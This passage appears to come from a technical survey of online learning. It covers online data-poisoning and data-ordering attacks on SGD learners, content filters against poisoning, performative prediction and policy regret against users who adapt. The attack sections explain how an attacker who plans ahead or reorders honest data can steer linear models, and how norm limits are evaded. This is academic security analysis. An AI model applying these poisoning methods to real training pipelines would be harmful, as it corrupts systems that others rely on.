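Except on a simple synthetic dataset, these attacks did more harm than an attack that ignored the order of the examples, and more than flipping the labels of the same number of examples. Learners with step sizes proportional to 1/t were the most vulnerable.

The running mean also uses steps proportional to 1/t, but it is robust because its constant is exactly 1, which gives every rating the same weight in the final estimate. With steps of 0.1/t, the first of 400 ratings has about 230 times the weight of the last. Wang and Chaudhuri likewise attribute the vulnerability to the model depending too much on a few early examples. They suggest using the average of the models from the second half of the stream but did not test it.

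An attacker on live traffic can't see the whole stream in advance. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, asked how much this matters. Their attacker can alter every example but is penalized for each change and for every step at which the model is far from the attacker's target. The attacker estimates the data distribution from the examples seen so far, plans a sequence of alterations using simulated future data, carries out only the first, then plans again.

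In the simplest test, the data came from two clusters centred on −1 and 1. The learner tracked two cluster centres, starting at −2 and 2, and the attacker wanted to push them to −3 and 3. The total costs over 500 steps were as follows.

| Attacker | Total cost |
|---|---|
| No attack | 3,643 |
| Minimises only the current step's cost | 3,372 |
| Plans ahead without knowing the future | 1,265 |
| Knows all future examples | 1,256 |

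Planning therefore achieved 99.6% of the saving possible with perfect foresight. The planner made large changes early on and then needed only small ones to hold the centres in place. An attacker that learned its strategy in advance by reinforcement learning (trial and error on simulated streams) had a cost of 1,267.

Zhang and colleagues then ran the attacks on ten real datasets, with streams of 300 examples. The attacker that planned ahead matched one that knew the future examples on all seven datasets where the planner had enough computing time to look 80 steps ahead. The attacker that planned and the one that learned in advance both had 1,000 earlier examples to work from.

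Keeping future data secret is thus a weak defence when the source is fixed, because the attacker can predict the data from the same regularity that lets the learner generalise. Zhang and colleagues proved that the attacker's loss from not knowing the distribution shrinks like 1/√n after n observed examples, at least when the set of possible examples is finite. But these attackers could alter every example, so the results do not show what someone who writes 1% of the traffic could do.

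### Filtering by content

A filter on gradient length cannot stop false examples whose gradients are of ordinary length. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, analysed four defences that restrict which examples the learner accepts, each against an attacker who knows the rule.

- A norm limit rejects any input vector longer than a set length.
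- A labelling rule lets the attacker submit inputs, but a person or a program assigns their labels.
- A centroid filter rejects an example that lies too far from the centre of its class.
- A slab filter also compares an example with its class centre but measures distance only along the line that joins the centres of the two classes.

For logistic regression, a gradient step moves the model along the input vector. An attacker with a target model can therefore send inputs that point from the current model towards the target. A norm limit never prevents this, because it doesn't restrict direction. The number of false examples needed grows only logarithmically with the precision the attacker wants.

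The centroid and slab filters fail in the same way if their thresholds are loose enough to admit vectors close to zero, because the attacker can then send short vectors in any direction. With tight thresholds, the attacker cannot reach some targets with any number of false examples, because every example the filter accepts pushes the model away from them. The labelling rule fails if the attacker can find inputs whose correct labels push the model in the desired direction, and works otherwise.

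Wang and colleagues tested all of these defences except the labelling rule, for which they lacked suitable labelling functions. The data were tumour measurements, film reviews and two sets of images. In the first experiment, attackers added 80 to 200 false examples at the end of the stream and tried to reverse the classifier. The norm limit was the weakest defence and the slab filter was the strongest. With its threshold set to keep 70% to 80% of honest examples, the slab filter still ruled out the reversal.

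In the second experiment, Wang and colleagues inserted false examples at random positions, making up 10% of the stream, and counted errors on honest examples during training. The slab filter again did best. Thresholds that kept 70% or 90% of the stream's honest examples usually gave the fewest errors, because tighter ones discarded too much useful data. Attacks did more damage on the harder task. They had little effect on the nine-feature tumour classifier, but under weak filters they caused more errors on film reviews than there were false examples.

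Wang and colleagues give two constructed cases that explain this difference. In both, the attacker adds one false example for every ten honest ones. In the first case, each input is 1 or −1 and the label is its sign. Every honest example reveals the whole rule, and the attacker can cause errors on at most 10% of them. In the second, there are 10,000 features and each honest example involves only one, but a single false example can change the model's coefficients for all of them. With probability above 99%, the attacker can then cause errors on at least half of the first million honest examples.

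The centroid and slab filters both depend on a clean set of examples from which the owner computes the class centres, and Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot alter this set. If the owner updated the centres from live traffic, an attacker could move them gradually, as in Kloft and Laskov's web server example. Without updates, the filters would eventually reject honest users whose data had changed.

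All these experiments date from 2010 to 2019 and test attacks on linear classifiers or cluster centres. Attacks on language models, covered in a later section, work differently because training on a few texts can add a specific response without damaging the rest of the model.

### Honest data in a harmful order

*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021) showed that an attacker could stop a model from learning, or teach it behaviour of the attacker's choice, by changing only the order in which the learner receives unaltered data. The experiments used training with many passes, but one pass in an order the attacker chose was enough to do damage.

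Two examples are enough to see why order matters. Let g_a and g_b be their gradients at the current model w, and let H_b be the curvature of the loss on b, which determines how its gradient changes as the model moves. Training on a and then on b gives approximately

w − η(g_a + g_b) + η²H_b g_a.

In the opposite order, the last term is η²H_a g_b. The main part of the update is the same in both orders, so order affects only a term of size η². For ratings of −1 and 1 with η = 0.01, swapping the order changes the estimate by 0.0002. But a long stream contains many pairs, and an attacker can order them all to shift the estimate in the same direction.

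An attacker could produce the earlier stream of 5,000 ratings of 1 followed by 5,000 of −1 by sorting a dataset of honest ratings. The best estimate for the whole dataset is 0.

| Step size | Last estimate | Average of all estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, 0.01 | −1.00 | 0.01 |
| 1/t | 0.00 | 0.69 |

The owner should use the average of the estimates with a constant step size and the last estimate with a 1/t step size. Neither choice is safe for every loss. The earlier stream of 6,000 ratings of 1 followed by 4,000 of −1 was also just a sorted dataset, and under the absolute loss the average failed on it even with a constant step size.

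If nobody controls the order, a random shuffle can replace independent draws. Each example is then a random pick from those that remain. In the dataset of 10,000 ratings, the mean of the remaining ratings typically differs from the overall mean by about 0.01 halfway through, and by about 0.1 when 100 are left. For most of the pass, the loss on each example as it arrives is therefore still a good measurement of the model's average loss on the whole dataset. This is why shuffled data allow nearly the same regret as independent draws, as Sachs and colleagues showed.

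Shuffling protects the order but not the content, and it protects the order only if the attacker cannot choose or predict the shuffle.

With live traffic, the owner can at best collect examples in a buffer and shuffle each batch before training. A buffer of 10,000 ratings would scatter a burst of 100 false ones, so an estimate with step size 0.01 would end up about 0.01 from the mean of the honest ratings instead of 0.63. But real changes in opinion would reach the model up to 10,000 ratings late.

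## Loan applicants and drivers who react to the model

Most people who change what they send to a model are not attacking it. A driver who reads that a road is slow takes another one, and a loan applicant who learns which figures a bank looks at tries to improve them. The data then depend on the model even though nobody is lying. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) develops a theory of this situation and calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict.

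### A forecast that changes the traffic

*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) uses travel times as its running example. If an app forecasts a short trip on some route, more people take the route and congest it, while a forecast of a long trip reduces traffic there.

Suppose the route normally takes 30 minutes and rain adds 12. Each minute by which the forecast w exceeds 30 keeps enough drivers away to shorten the trip by s minutes. On a rainy day, the trip then takes

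42 − s(w − 30) minutes.

With s = 0.5, a forecast of 42 minutes keeps so many drivers away that the trip takes 36. The app retrains and forecasts 36, which attracts drivers, and the trip takes 39. Further retraining gives 37.5, then 38.25, and the forecasts settle at 38 minutes, which is how long the trip takes when the app forecasts 38.

That forecast is performatively stable, meaning it is optimal for the data that result from deploying it. Retraining on those data returns the same model. Here it is also the best possible forecast, since its error is zero.

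To measure how strongly users react, let 𝒟(w) be the distribution of examples that arrive after the owner deploys model w. The sensitivity s limits how far this distribution moves when the model changes from w to u:

W₁(𝒟(w), 𝒟(u)) ≤ s‖w − u‖.

W₁ is the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a pile of earth, W₁ is the smallest average distance the earth must travel to turn one pile into the other. For example, making every trip three minutes longer moves the distribution of trip times by three.

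This description leaves out users' memory of earlier models. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that users in the basic setting react to each model as if it were the first one deployed.

### SGD that redeploys after every example

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues studied one-pass SGD when the owner deploys the new model after every step. They call this greedy deployment. The algorithm is unchanged, but example t now comes from 𝒟(wₜ).

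Their result needs a γ-strongly convex loss (earlier sections wrote λ for this constant). The loss must also be β-smooth, which here means that its gradient changes by at most β times the distance that either the model or the example moves. For the squared loss (w − z)²/2, both constants are 1. If

s < γ/β,

there is exactly one stable model v, and the expected squared distance between SGD's model and v shrinks like 1/k after k deployments. This is the usual rate for a strongly convex loss with a fixed source.

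Like the proof of the regret bound, this proof tracks the squared distance from wₜ to a fixed model, here v. Each step lowers the squared distance by 2ηgₜ·(wₜ − v), up to a term of order η².

1. If the example came from 𝒟(v), strong convexity would make the expected value of gₜ·(wₜ − v) at least γ‖wₜ − v‖², because v is the best model for those data.
2. The example actually comes from 𝒟(wₜ), which is at most s‖wₜ − v‖ away from 𝒟(v). This changes the expected gradient by at most β times that distance, so the pull towards v weakens by at most sβ‖wₜ − v‖².
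3. The noise in a single example adds η²σ², as it does with a fixed source.

Together these give

E‖wₜ₊₁ − v‖² ≤ (1 − 2η(γ − sβ) + η²L²(1 + sβ/γ)²)·E‖wₜ − v‖² + η²σ²,

where L limits how fast the gradients grow as the model moves away from the best one for the current data. The L term is negligible for small steps. What remains is the recursion for a fixed source, with γ − sβ in place of γ.

So the proof requires each example to be a fresh draw from the distribution that the current model induces, and that distribution to change slowly enough as the model changes. The examples don't have to be identically distributed.

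The rate stays at 1/k, but the constant can become very large. For large k, the bound on the squared distance is proportional to 1/((γ − sβ)²k). With γ = β = 1, the bound is 4 times as large at s = 0.5 as with a fixed source, and 100 times as large at s = 0.9.

### Ratings that follow the published estimate

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues test the theory on the estimation of a mean. In terms of the rating website, suppose the scale is unlimited and publishing an estimate w leads visitors to answer 10 + sw on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A stable estimate must equal the mean answer that it causes, so w = 10 + sw, or

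w = 10/(1 − s).

The stable estimate is 20 at s = 0.5 and 100 at s = 0.9. At s = 1 there is no stable estimate, because visitors always answer 10 more than the site publishes.

The step size matters much more here than with a fixed source. The running mean, which uses steps of 1/t, was best when visitors ignored the estimate. At s = 0.9, each new rating mostly repeats what the site has just published, and the running mean gives it little weight. The theorem's steps are eventually ten times as large. The table shows the expected estimate under both rules, starting from 10.

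| Ratings received | Running mean | Step size from the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 58 | 60 |
| 10,000 | 66 | 93 |
| 1,000,000 | 79 | 99.9 |

The theorem's steps start small as a precaution and later become larger than the running mean's. The running mean needs about a thousand times as many ratings as it has already received to halve its remaining distance from 100.

An owner may keep the step size constant because users also drift for reasons unrelated to the model. This avoids the slowdown but makes the estimate noisier. Its variance settles at about ησ²/(2(1 − s)), which at s = 0.9 is ten times what it would be if users did not react to the model.

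### What fails at the threshold

At s = 1, the estimate rises forever. If the site caps the estimate at 100, it rises to 100 and stays there. This is formally a stable point, because visitors answer 110 on average and 100 is the closest permitted estimate. Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model always exists if the set of allowed models is bounded, the loss is convex and continuous, and the sensitivity is finite. The owner can therefore conclude little about how good a model is from the fact that a stable one exists.

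Above the threshold, a stable model can exist, but SGD may still fail to reach it. With s = 1.5, an estimate of −20 is stable, since visitors answer 10 − 30 = −20. But if the site publishes −19, they answer −18.5, so the next step raises the estimate, moving it further from −20. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use a construction of this kind to show that no choice of step sizes makes SGD converge to the stable model.

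The threshold is sharp only as a guarantee that covers all reactions of a given strength. Visitors who copy the estimate push the model in the direction it is already moving, whereas drivers push against the forecast. In the traffic example, the pull towards the stable forecast therefore has strength 1 + s instead of 1 − s, so SGD with small steps converges no matter how strongly drivers react. Full retraining can still overshoot. When s = 1.5, the stable forecast is 34.8 minutes, but repeated retraining from a forecast of 42 minutes gives 24, then 51, then 10.5.

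If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, γ is zero and the theorem doesn't cover any reaction, however weak. This matters for logistic regression, which the click predictor uses, because its loss becomes very flat for large coefficients. Perdomo and colleagues suggest adding a penalty on the square of the parameters, which makes the loss strongly convex. The penalty also affects which model is stable. At s = 1, a penalty of w²/8 gives a stable estimate of 40, and a penalty of w²/4 gives 20. In both cases visitors still answer 10 more than the estimate.

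### A stable model need not be the best one

SGD computes each gradient as if the data would stay the same when the model changes. It therefore does not account for any benefit from changing users' behaviour, and it converges to a stable model. The best model, which Perdomo and colleagues call performatively optimal, has the lowest risk on the data it leads users to produce.

A biased coin illustrates the difference between the stable model and the best model. A feature x is 1 or −1 with equal odds, and the model predicts a probability of 0.5 + wx for heads. The true probability is 0.5 + μx + swx, so a confident prediction makes the predicted outcome more likely. The stable model has w = μ/(1 − s), and the best model has w = μ/(1 − 2s).

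For μ = s = 0.2, the stable model has w = 0.25. When x = 1, it predicts heads with a probability of 75%, which matches how often heads comes up. Its expected squared error is 0.1875. The best model has w = 0.33 and predicts 83%, although heads comes up only 77% of the time. Its error is lower, at 0.1833, because its exaggerated predictions make the coin more predictable. Retraining would correct the exaggeration but raise the error.

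The gap between the stable model and the best one is small in this case. In general, Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between them is at most 2sK/γ, where s measures how strongly people react to the model, K is the most that the loss can change when an example moves by one unit, and γ measures how strongly the loss curves. The two models are therefore close when reactions are weak and the loss is strongly curved.

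Otherwise the stable model can be very poor, and Farina and Perdomo (2026) note in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that it can even have the highest risk of any model. We can build such a case from the ratings. Suppose the site may publish any estimate w from −0.5 to 0.5, and half its visitors answer 1 − |w|/2 while the other half answer −(1 − |w|/2). The mean is always zero, so the only stable estimate is 0, and SGD converges to it because s is only 0.5. Publishing 0 has a risk of 0.5. Publishing 0.4 moves visitors' answers closer to zero and lowers the risk to 0.4, and every other permitted estimate except 0 also has a risk below 0.5.

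An owner might settle for stability because, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, the owner can check it by deploying one model and retraining on the data that come back. To confirm that a model is the best, however, the owner has to know how users would react to every other model.

### Credit applicants and less frequent deployment

An owner can also deploy less often. Under lazy deployment, SGD takes many steps on data from the last deployed model before the owner releases a new one. With enough steps between releases, each deployment is nearly equivalent to full retraining, which multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most sβ/γ. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that if the number of examples between deployments grows slightly faster than k^α, the squared distance after k deployments falls like 1/k^α, again if s < γ/β.

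Lazy deployment needs fewer deployments but more examples. Ignoring constants, greedy deployment needs 10,000 examples and 10,000 deployments to reach a squared distance of 0.0001. Lazy deployment with α = 2 needs about 100 deployments but more than 300,000 examples. Products that redeploy every few hours, which a later section covers, also use lazy deployment.

Lazy deployment also works better when users react strongly to the model. The data distribution stays fixed between deployments, so SGD benefits from the full curvature γ instead of γ − sβ. In the experiments with the Gaussian mean, greedy deployment did better when s was small, but lazy deployment did better when s was close to 1.

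Mendler-Dünner and colleagues then simulated a bank, using 18,357 records from a public credit-scoring dataset, each with ten features. The bank uses a penalised logistic regression to predict who will default. Applicants see the model and adjust three of their features, such as the number of open credit lines, to lower their predicted risk. The change in each feature is s times the model's coefficient for that feature. Adjusting the features doesn't change whether an applicant repays. SGD processes one adjusted applicant at a time.

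For this loss, γ is 0.054 and β is 4.72, so the threshold γ/β is about 0.011. The guarantee therefore holds only if applicants react very weakly to the model.

At s = 0.001, well below the threshold, greedy deployment did better than lazy deployment. At s = 100, almost 9,000 times the threshold, lazy deployment came much closer to the stable model after the same number of examples, and its advantage grew when the bank waited longer between deployments.

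No theorem covers the second setting. The researchers found the stable model there by retraining until the result stopped changing. This convergence again shows that the threshold describes a worst case. They chose the step sizes at s = 100 partly by trial and error. The simulation uses only two values of s, a factor of 100,000 apart, so it can't show where lazy deployment starts to do better.

### Reactions that carry over from earlier models

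In the settings covered so far, users react immediately and only to the current model. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Adaptive Data* (Che, Dong and Tong, 2024) studies streams in which each example also depends on the previous one, and therefore indirectly on all earlier models.

One example is a service provider that adjusts its price after every customer. The price affects how many people come, and the provider uses the waiting time to judge whether the price is too low. But if earlier prices were very low, the queue is still long, and today's customers wait longer than they eventually would at today's price. The provider then raises the price too far. Control engineers know that delayed feedback of this kind can cause oscillations.

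One remedy is to update the price only after the queue has settled. This works, but the provider has to know how long to wait. Che and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, SGD converges even if it updates the price after every customer.

- With a fixed model, the system forgets its starting point exponentially fast. Two queues of different lengths become alike if they face the same price and the same arrivals.
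- The system keeps returning to ordinary states, so that extremely long queues are rare and short-lived.
- A small change in the model causes only a small change in how one example leads to the next.
- The gradient of the long-run cost changes smoothly with the model, and the gradient estimates may be large only when the system is in an extreme state.

The rates depend on the speed of forgetting through the mixing time τ, roughly the number of examples needed for the distance from the long-run distribution to fall to a quarter. If visitors' opinions move a tenth of the way towards their new long-run value with every rating, τ is about 14. The rates after T examples are as follows.

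| Long-run cost | What shrinks | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | Squared distance from the best model | τ(log T)²/T |
| Convex | Excess cost of the averaged model | τ²(log T)⁴/√T |
| Not convex | Smallest squared gradient so far | τ(log T)²/√T |

These are the same rates as for a fixed source, apart from the logarithms and τ. SGD doesn't require knowledge of τ. The result in an earlier section for dependence that fades with time is similar, but there the long-run distribution was the same for every model.

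These rates are for convergence to the model with the lowest long-run risk, which is a stronger guarantee than convergence to a stable model. They require a gradient that includes users' reactions. For the ratings with mean 10 + sw, plain SGD uses w − z, while the gradient of the long-run risk is (1 − s)(w − z). At s = 1.5 the extra factor is negative and reverses every step, so the estimate converges to −20 instead of moving away from it. But the owner has to know s to compute this factor.

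Che and colleagues compute such gradients from a formula for the system. In another of their examples, a shop sets its stock level, and customers who find the shelf empty buy less the next time. The shop uses the formula that links one day's demand to the next to track how a slightly higher stock level would have changed demand each day. An owner who doesn't know how users react has no such formula.

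### When no single model is stable

Finite sensitivity is a strong assumption because many institutions act when a prediction crosses a cutoff, where a tiny change in the model can abruptly change the outcome. Farina and Perdomo give the example of public schools in Wisconsin, where students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff receive extra help, so their actual chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff.

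If users' responses can jump when the model changes slightly, there may be no stable model. Suppose the rating site publishes an estimate between 0 and 1, and every visitor answers 1 if the estimate is at most ½ and 0 if it is higher. No estimate matches the answers it produces, so full retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever, with a loss of ½ each time.

Even if a stable model exists, finding it can be infeasible. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the ratio sβ/γ is slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. Researchers think it unlikely that any efficient algorithm exists for such problems. The result holds even for squared loss and users whose answers shift linearly with the model.

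The ratio at which the problem becomes hard depends on the accuracy the owner wants. For an accuracy of 0.001, some hard cases have ratios of at most 1.07. Anagnostides and colleagues also show that an algorithm that learns about users only by retraining may need a number of retrainings that grows exponentially with the number of parameters, so replacing SGD with a cleverer method of this kind would not fix the failure above the threshold. They have an algorithm whose running time grows slowly as the accuracy improves only for ratios that exceed 1 by a tiny amount, on the order of the fourth power of the desired accuracy.

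Farina and Perdomo avoid both obstacles by letting the owner deploy a mixture, meaning a model chosen at random from several. Users react to the model they actually encounter. The mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower expected loss than the mixture on all the data the mixture produces.

They prove that a learner with low regret always produces such a mixture. If the owner picks one of the models w₁, …, w_T uniformly at random, no single model can beat the mixture by more than the regret bound divided by T. The result holds however users react, even if their reactions jump.

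The proof is nearly the same as the earlier argument about users who choose a new distribution each round, with 𝒟ₜ = 𝒟(wₜ). Dividing the earlier regret bounds for one-pass SGD by T shows that the mixture is stable to within 1.5·DG/√T for a convex loss and G²(1 + ln T)/(2γT) for a strongly convex one.

On the site with the jump at ½, SGD with steps of 1/t produces the estimates 0, 1, ½, ⅔, ½, ⅗ and so on, approaching ½. About half the ratings are 1 and half are 0, and the average loss approaches ⅛. No fixed estimate has a lower loss on these ratings, so the mixture of estimates becomes stable. It also becomes nearly as good as the best single model, which is ½. The estimate ½ alone is not stable, because a site that always published it would receive only ratings of 1.

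A mixture's stability can mean much less than this. With s = 0.9 and 10,000 ratings, the running mean from the earlier table produces a mixture of models that is stable to within about 0.05, although the last estimate is 66 and the stable one is 100. The average loss of these models is about 7, while the estimate 100 would have a loss of 0.005 on the ratings it causes. The mixture still counts as stable because the ratings rose along with the estimates, so no fixed number fits all of them well, and the owner has no reason based on those ratings to replace the mixture with a single model.

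### Fewer deployments and a single model

SGD needs a great many deployments to reach a stable mixture. With DG = 1, the bound for convex losses requires 2.25 million deployments to reduce the gap to 0.001. A large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of examples a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year.

A follow-up paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), explains without reference to SGD why a stable mixture exists. If a critic names one alternative model and the owner then chooses a mixture to compete with it, the owner can do equally well by deploying the critic's model. For convex losses, the minimax theorem of game theory implies that the owner can do essentially as well by choosing first, so there are mixtures that no alternative beats by more than an arbitrarily small margin.

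This argument also gives an algorithm. At each deployment, the owner collects enough examples to estimate the expected gradient accurately. By convexity, the deployed model does at least as well on its own data as every alternative on one side of a plane defined by this gradient. The owner then chooses the next model from the region that no earlier deployment has covered. When almost none of that region is left, the owner solves a linear program to find how often the mixture should use each deployed model.

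The method takes about d·log(1/δ) deployments for d parameters and a gap of δ, up to logarithmic factors, which is on the order of 70 for ten parameters and a gap of 0.001. When δ is at most 1/d, no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. But each deployment needs about 1/δ² examples, or a million here, so the method uses far more data than SGD.

The algorithm's mixtures meet a slightly stronger condition than stability. When s is at most γ/β, this condition ensures that the average of the models in the mixture is also a stable model. Stable mixtures in general lack this property. The running mean's models average about 63, but visitors who see an estimate of 63 answer about 66, so that average is not stable.

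All of this requires a convex loss. Farina and Perdomo give an example with a non-convex loss where some alternative beats every mixture by at least ¼. In their example, visitors answer exactly what the site publishes, and the loss is 1 − (z − w)², which is lowest when the estimate is far from the answer. The guarantee therefore doesn't extend to neural networks.

For convex losses, the result extends to several model owners. For example, drivers choose among several navigation apps, and traffic depends on all the apps' forecasts. According to the first paper by Farina and Perdomo, earlier convergence results required the squares of the apps' ratios sβ/γ to add up to less than 1. Four apps with a ratio of 0.5 each fail this condition. If every app instead runs a learner with low regret, their joint sequence of models is stable on average, meaning no app could lower its loss on the data it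 received by switching to one fixed model.

The same proof covers users who react to the entire history of models, with no mixing condition. But it compares models only on the data that arrived, which users produced in response to the learner's own sequence of models. Users might have behaved differently if the learner had deployed another model from the start, and measuring the learner against that possibility requires policy regret.

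## Users who remember how the model treated them

*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) argues that ordinary regret loses much of its meaning when users react to the model, because they would have sent the comparison model a different stream of data.

Let fₜ(w₁, …, wₜ) be the loss in round t, between 0 and 1, when users have met the models w₁ to wₜ in that order. Ordinary regret against a fixed model u is

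Σ fₜ(w₁, …, wₜ) − Σ fₜ(w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, u).

In the second sum, users react to the learner's past models while the rival secretly uses u, which could never happen. A learner can therefore keep its regret low either by lowering its own loss or by provoking users into behaviour that would be bad for every rival. Arora and colleagues propose policy regret instead,

Σ fₜ(w₁, …, wₜ) − min_u Σ fₜ(u, …, u),

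which compares the learner with a model that users would have met from the first round on. If users ignore past models, the two definitions agree.

### Users who never forgive

Suppose a shop's chatbot can greet customers formally or with a joke, and it greets the first customer with a joke. That customer takes offence and tells everyone, and from then on all customers give every reply the worst rating, even the formal ones. If the chatbot had been formal from the start, they would all have been content.

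Over a million rounds, the chatbot's loss is 999,999. Its ordinary regret is zero, because the angry customers would have given a formal reply the worst rating too, but its policy regret is 999,999.

Arora and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove that no learner can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than T. The learner has to choose its first reply before it has any information about its users, and its later replies can't change the outcome. One-pass SGD begins at a known starting point, so some possible user base will always take offence at exactly that model. Randomising the first reply doesn't help much. If the chatbot has ten greetings, the users may accept only the one it is least likely to use, in which case it offends them with at least 90% probability.

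The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers all users, but a particular learner may still do well. A chatbot that happened to start with a formal tone would have pleased these customers easily.

Users can also do harm by reacting to the whole history, not just the first round. EXP3, a standard method for learners that see only the loss of the option they chose, picks options at random and adjusts the probabilities after every round. Arora and colleagues describe an adversary that runs a copy of EXP3 on the history and sets each option's loss equal to the copy's current probability of choosing it, as if people tired of whatever the model favoured. EXP3 ends up choosing all options equally often, so with two options it loses about ½ per round. If the learner had always chosen the same option, the copy would have lowered that option's probability, and the average loss would have gone to zero.

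### Users who forget after m rounds

Arora and colleagues show how to turn a learner with low ordinary regret into one with low policy regret when the loss depends only on the current model and the m models before it.

1. Divide the stream into blocks of τ rounds, with τ greater than m.
2. Hold the model fixed throughout each block.
3. At the end of the block, update the model once, using the average loss over the block.

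This resembles lazy deployment, except that the learner makes only one update between releases. If the original learner's regret over J rounds is at most R(J), then

policy regret ≤ τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

The first term arises because the learner makes T/τ updates, each of which stands for τ rounds. For the second term, suppose a rival model u replaces the learner's models at the start of a block. Users still remember the learner's models for m rounds, so u's loss in each of those rounds may differ by up to 1 from what it would have been if u had been used all along. After that, users remember only u and behave as if it had always been there. Ordinary regret therefore gets u's loss wrong by at most m per block. The last term covers the rounds left over if the blocks don't fill the stream exactly.

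With R(J) = √J, T = 1,000,000, m = 1 and τ = 100, the bound is 10,000 + 10,000 + 100 = 20,100, or about 0.02 per round. Without blocks, the same learner's ordinary regret is at most 1,000, or 0.001 per round.

Longer blocks increase the first term and reduce the second. A block length of about m^(2/3)T^(1/3) balances them and gives a bound of order m^(1/3)T^(2/3). These are the figures for a million rounds:

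| Rounds that users remember | Block length | Bound on policy regret per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 464 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 2,154 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.21 |
| 10,000 | 46,416 | 0.48 |

Updating less often isn't enough to give one-pass SGD this guarantee. R has to bound the regret on the block losses, which depend on how users react to the model within the block, and SGD's gradient ignores that reaction. On one rating site in the previous section, SGD settled at an estimate with a loss of 0.5, although another estimate would have had a loss of 0.4. Longer blocks don't change this, so policy regret there grows by about 0.1 per round.

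A learner that uses only the losses it incurred avoids this error but has less information. For convex losses, Arora and colleagues obtain a bound of order T^(4/5) for such a learner, with a constant that grows with the number of parameters.

### The price of waiting

A model that changes only once every 100 rounds lags behind its users. In the earlier example of a site where the mean opinion rises by 0.01 with every rating, the best constant step size kept the squared error at 0.057. If the site instead holds its estimate fixed for 100 ratings and then resets it to the mean of those ratings, the estimate is on average 100 ratings out of date, and its squared error averages about 1.1.

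Occasional jumps in the best model do less harm. If it changes s times, the block method's bound rises by sτ, provided the original learner can follow such changes. Ten changes would add 1,000 to the 20,100 above, plus any increase in R.

Arora and colleagues left open whether a better method could avoid the blocks. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) proved that the order T^(2/3) is the best possible in general. In its construction, the learner chooses between two options and loses an extra 1 whenever it switches, as if users resented every redesign. The loss of the first option wanders at random, and the loss of the second is always higher or always lower by T^(−1/3), which is 0.01 for a million rounds. A learner that sees only the loss of the option it chose cannot tell which is better unless it switches. It needs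 about T^(2/3) switches to find out, which add about 10,000 to its loss over a million rounds. If it switches less, it risks losing an extra 0.01 in every round.

If the learner sees the losses of both options and users penalize it only for switching, its regret is only of order √T. But Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that users who remember the learner's last two choices can force regret of order T^(2/3), even when it sees both losses.

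In these proofs, the losses can drift out of any fixed range. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (2013) established the lower bound for losses between 0 and 1, up to a logarithmic factor. *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Gan, 2026) found the exact order, which is (T/log T)^(2/3) for a fixed number of options. Holding one option throughout each block is therefore slightly worse than optimal. Gan's learner switches up to four times at random moments within a block and gives most weight to the losses just before and after a switch, because they have drifted little in that time and the difference between the options is easier to detect.

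### How long is a grudge?

The memory m counts examples rather than days, so it grows with traffic, but so does T. If users remember a week and the owner measures regret over a year, m/T is 7/365 however busy the site is. With R(J) = √J, the balanced blocks then last 26 days and the bound is 0.61 per round, which is weak because no loss can exceed 1. Over ten years, the bound falls to 0.26. If a customer closes their account for good, m is not finite.

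Users who remember only the last round can still be influenced by much earlier ones, because players can pass information forward through their own actions. Suppose each visitor reads only the latest review and copies its verdict. If one offended visitor writes a hostile review, all later reviews will be hostile too. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* and prove that a memory of one round can be enough to rule out low regret in their setting.

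They instead assume that users' memory fades. If two histories agree in the last L rounds, the probabilities of any reaction after them differ by at most a factor of 1/(1 − γ^(L+1)), where γ is below 1. With γ = 0.5, the probabilities differ by at most about 0.1% if the last nine rounds agree. Under this assumption, someone who has just read a hostile review must still have some chance of writing a friendly one, so the chain of hostile reviews eventually ends.

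*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) allows unlimited memory but requires the total effect of the past on the losses to stay within order √T over T rounds. For a million rounds, that averages about 0.001 per round, whereas the chatbot's offended customers raise the loss by 1 every time.

If losses are convex and users' memory fades in a known way, the learner doesn't need to divide training into blocks. In *Online Convex Optimization with Unbounded Memory*, Kumar, Dean and Kleinberg (2022) have the learner calculate the loss each model would have had if users had faced it from the start, and train on that loss. This gives policy regret of order √T. The T^(2/3) lower bound doesn't apply because small changes to the model have only small effects in this setting.

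In one of their applications, the population moves a fraction 1 − ρ of the way towards its long-run response each round. The bound grows roughly like 1/√(1 − ρ), so it about triples when ρ rises from 0.9 to 0.99. But the learner has to know both ρ and the long-run response to each model, and few model owners know these things about their users.

### Users with goals of their own

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that low policy regret can be incompatible with low ordinary regret, even though low policy regret is harder to achieve. The paper's example can be retold with a news site that decides at each visit whether to show a pop-up advert. Readers come only if the last two pages had no pop-up. When they come, the site earns ½ without a pop-up and 1 with one.

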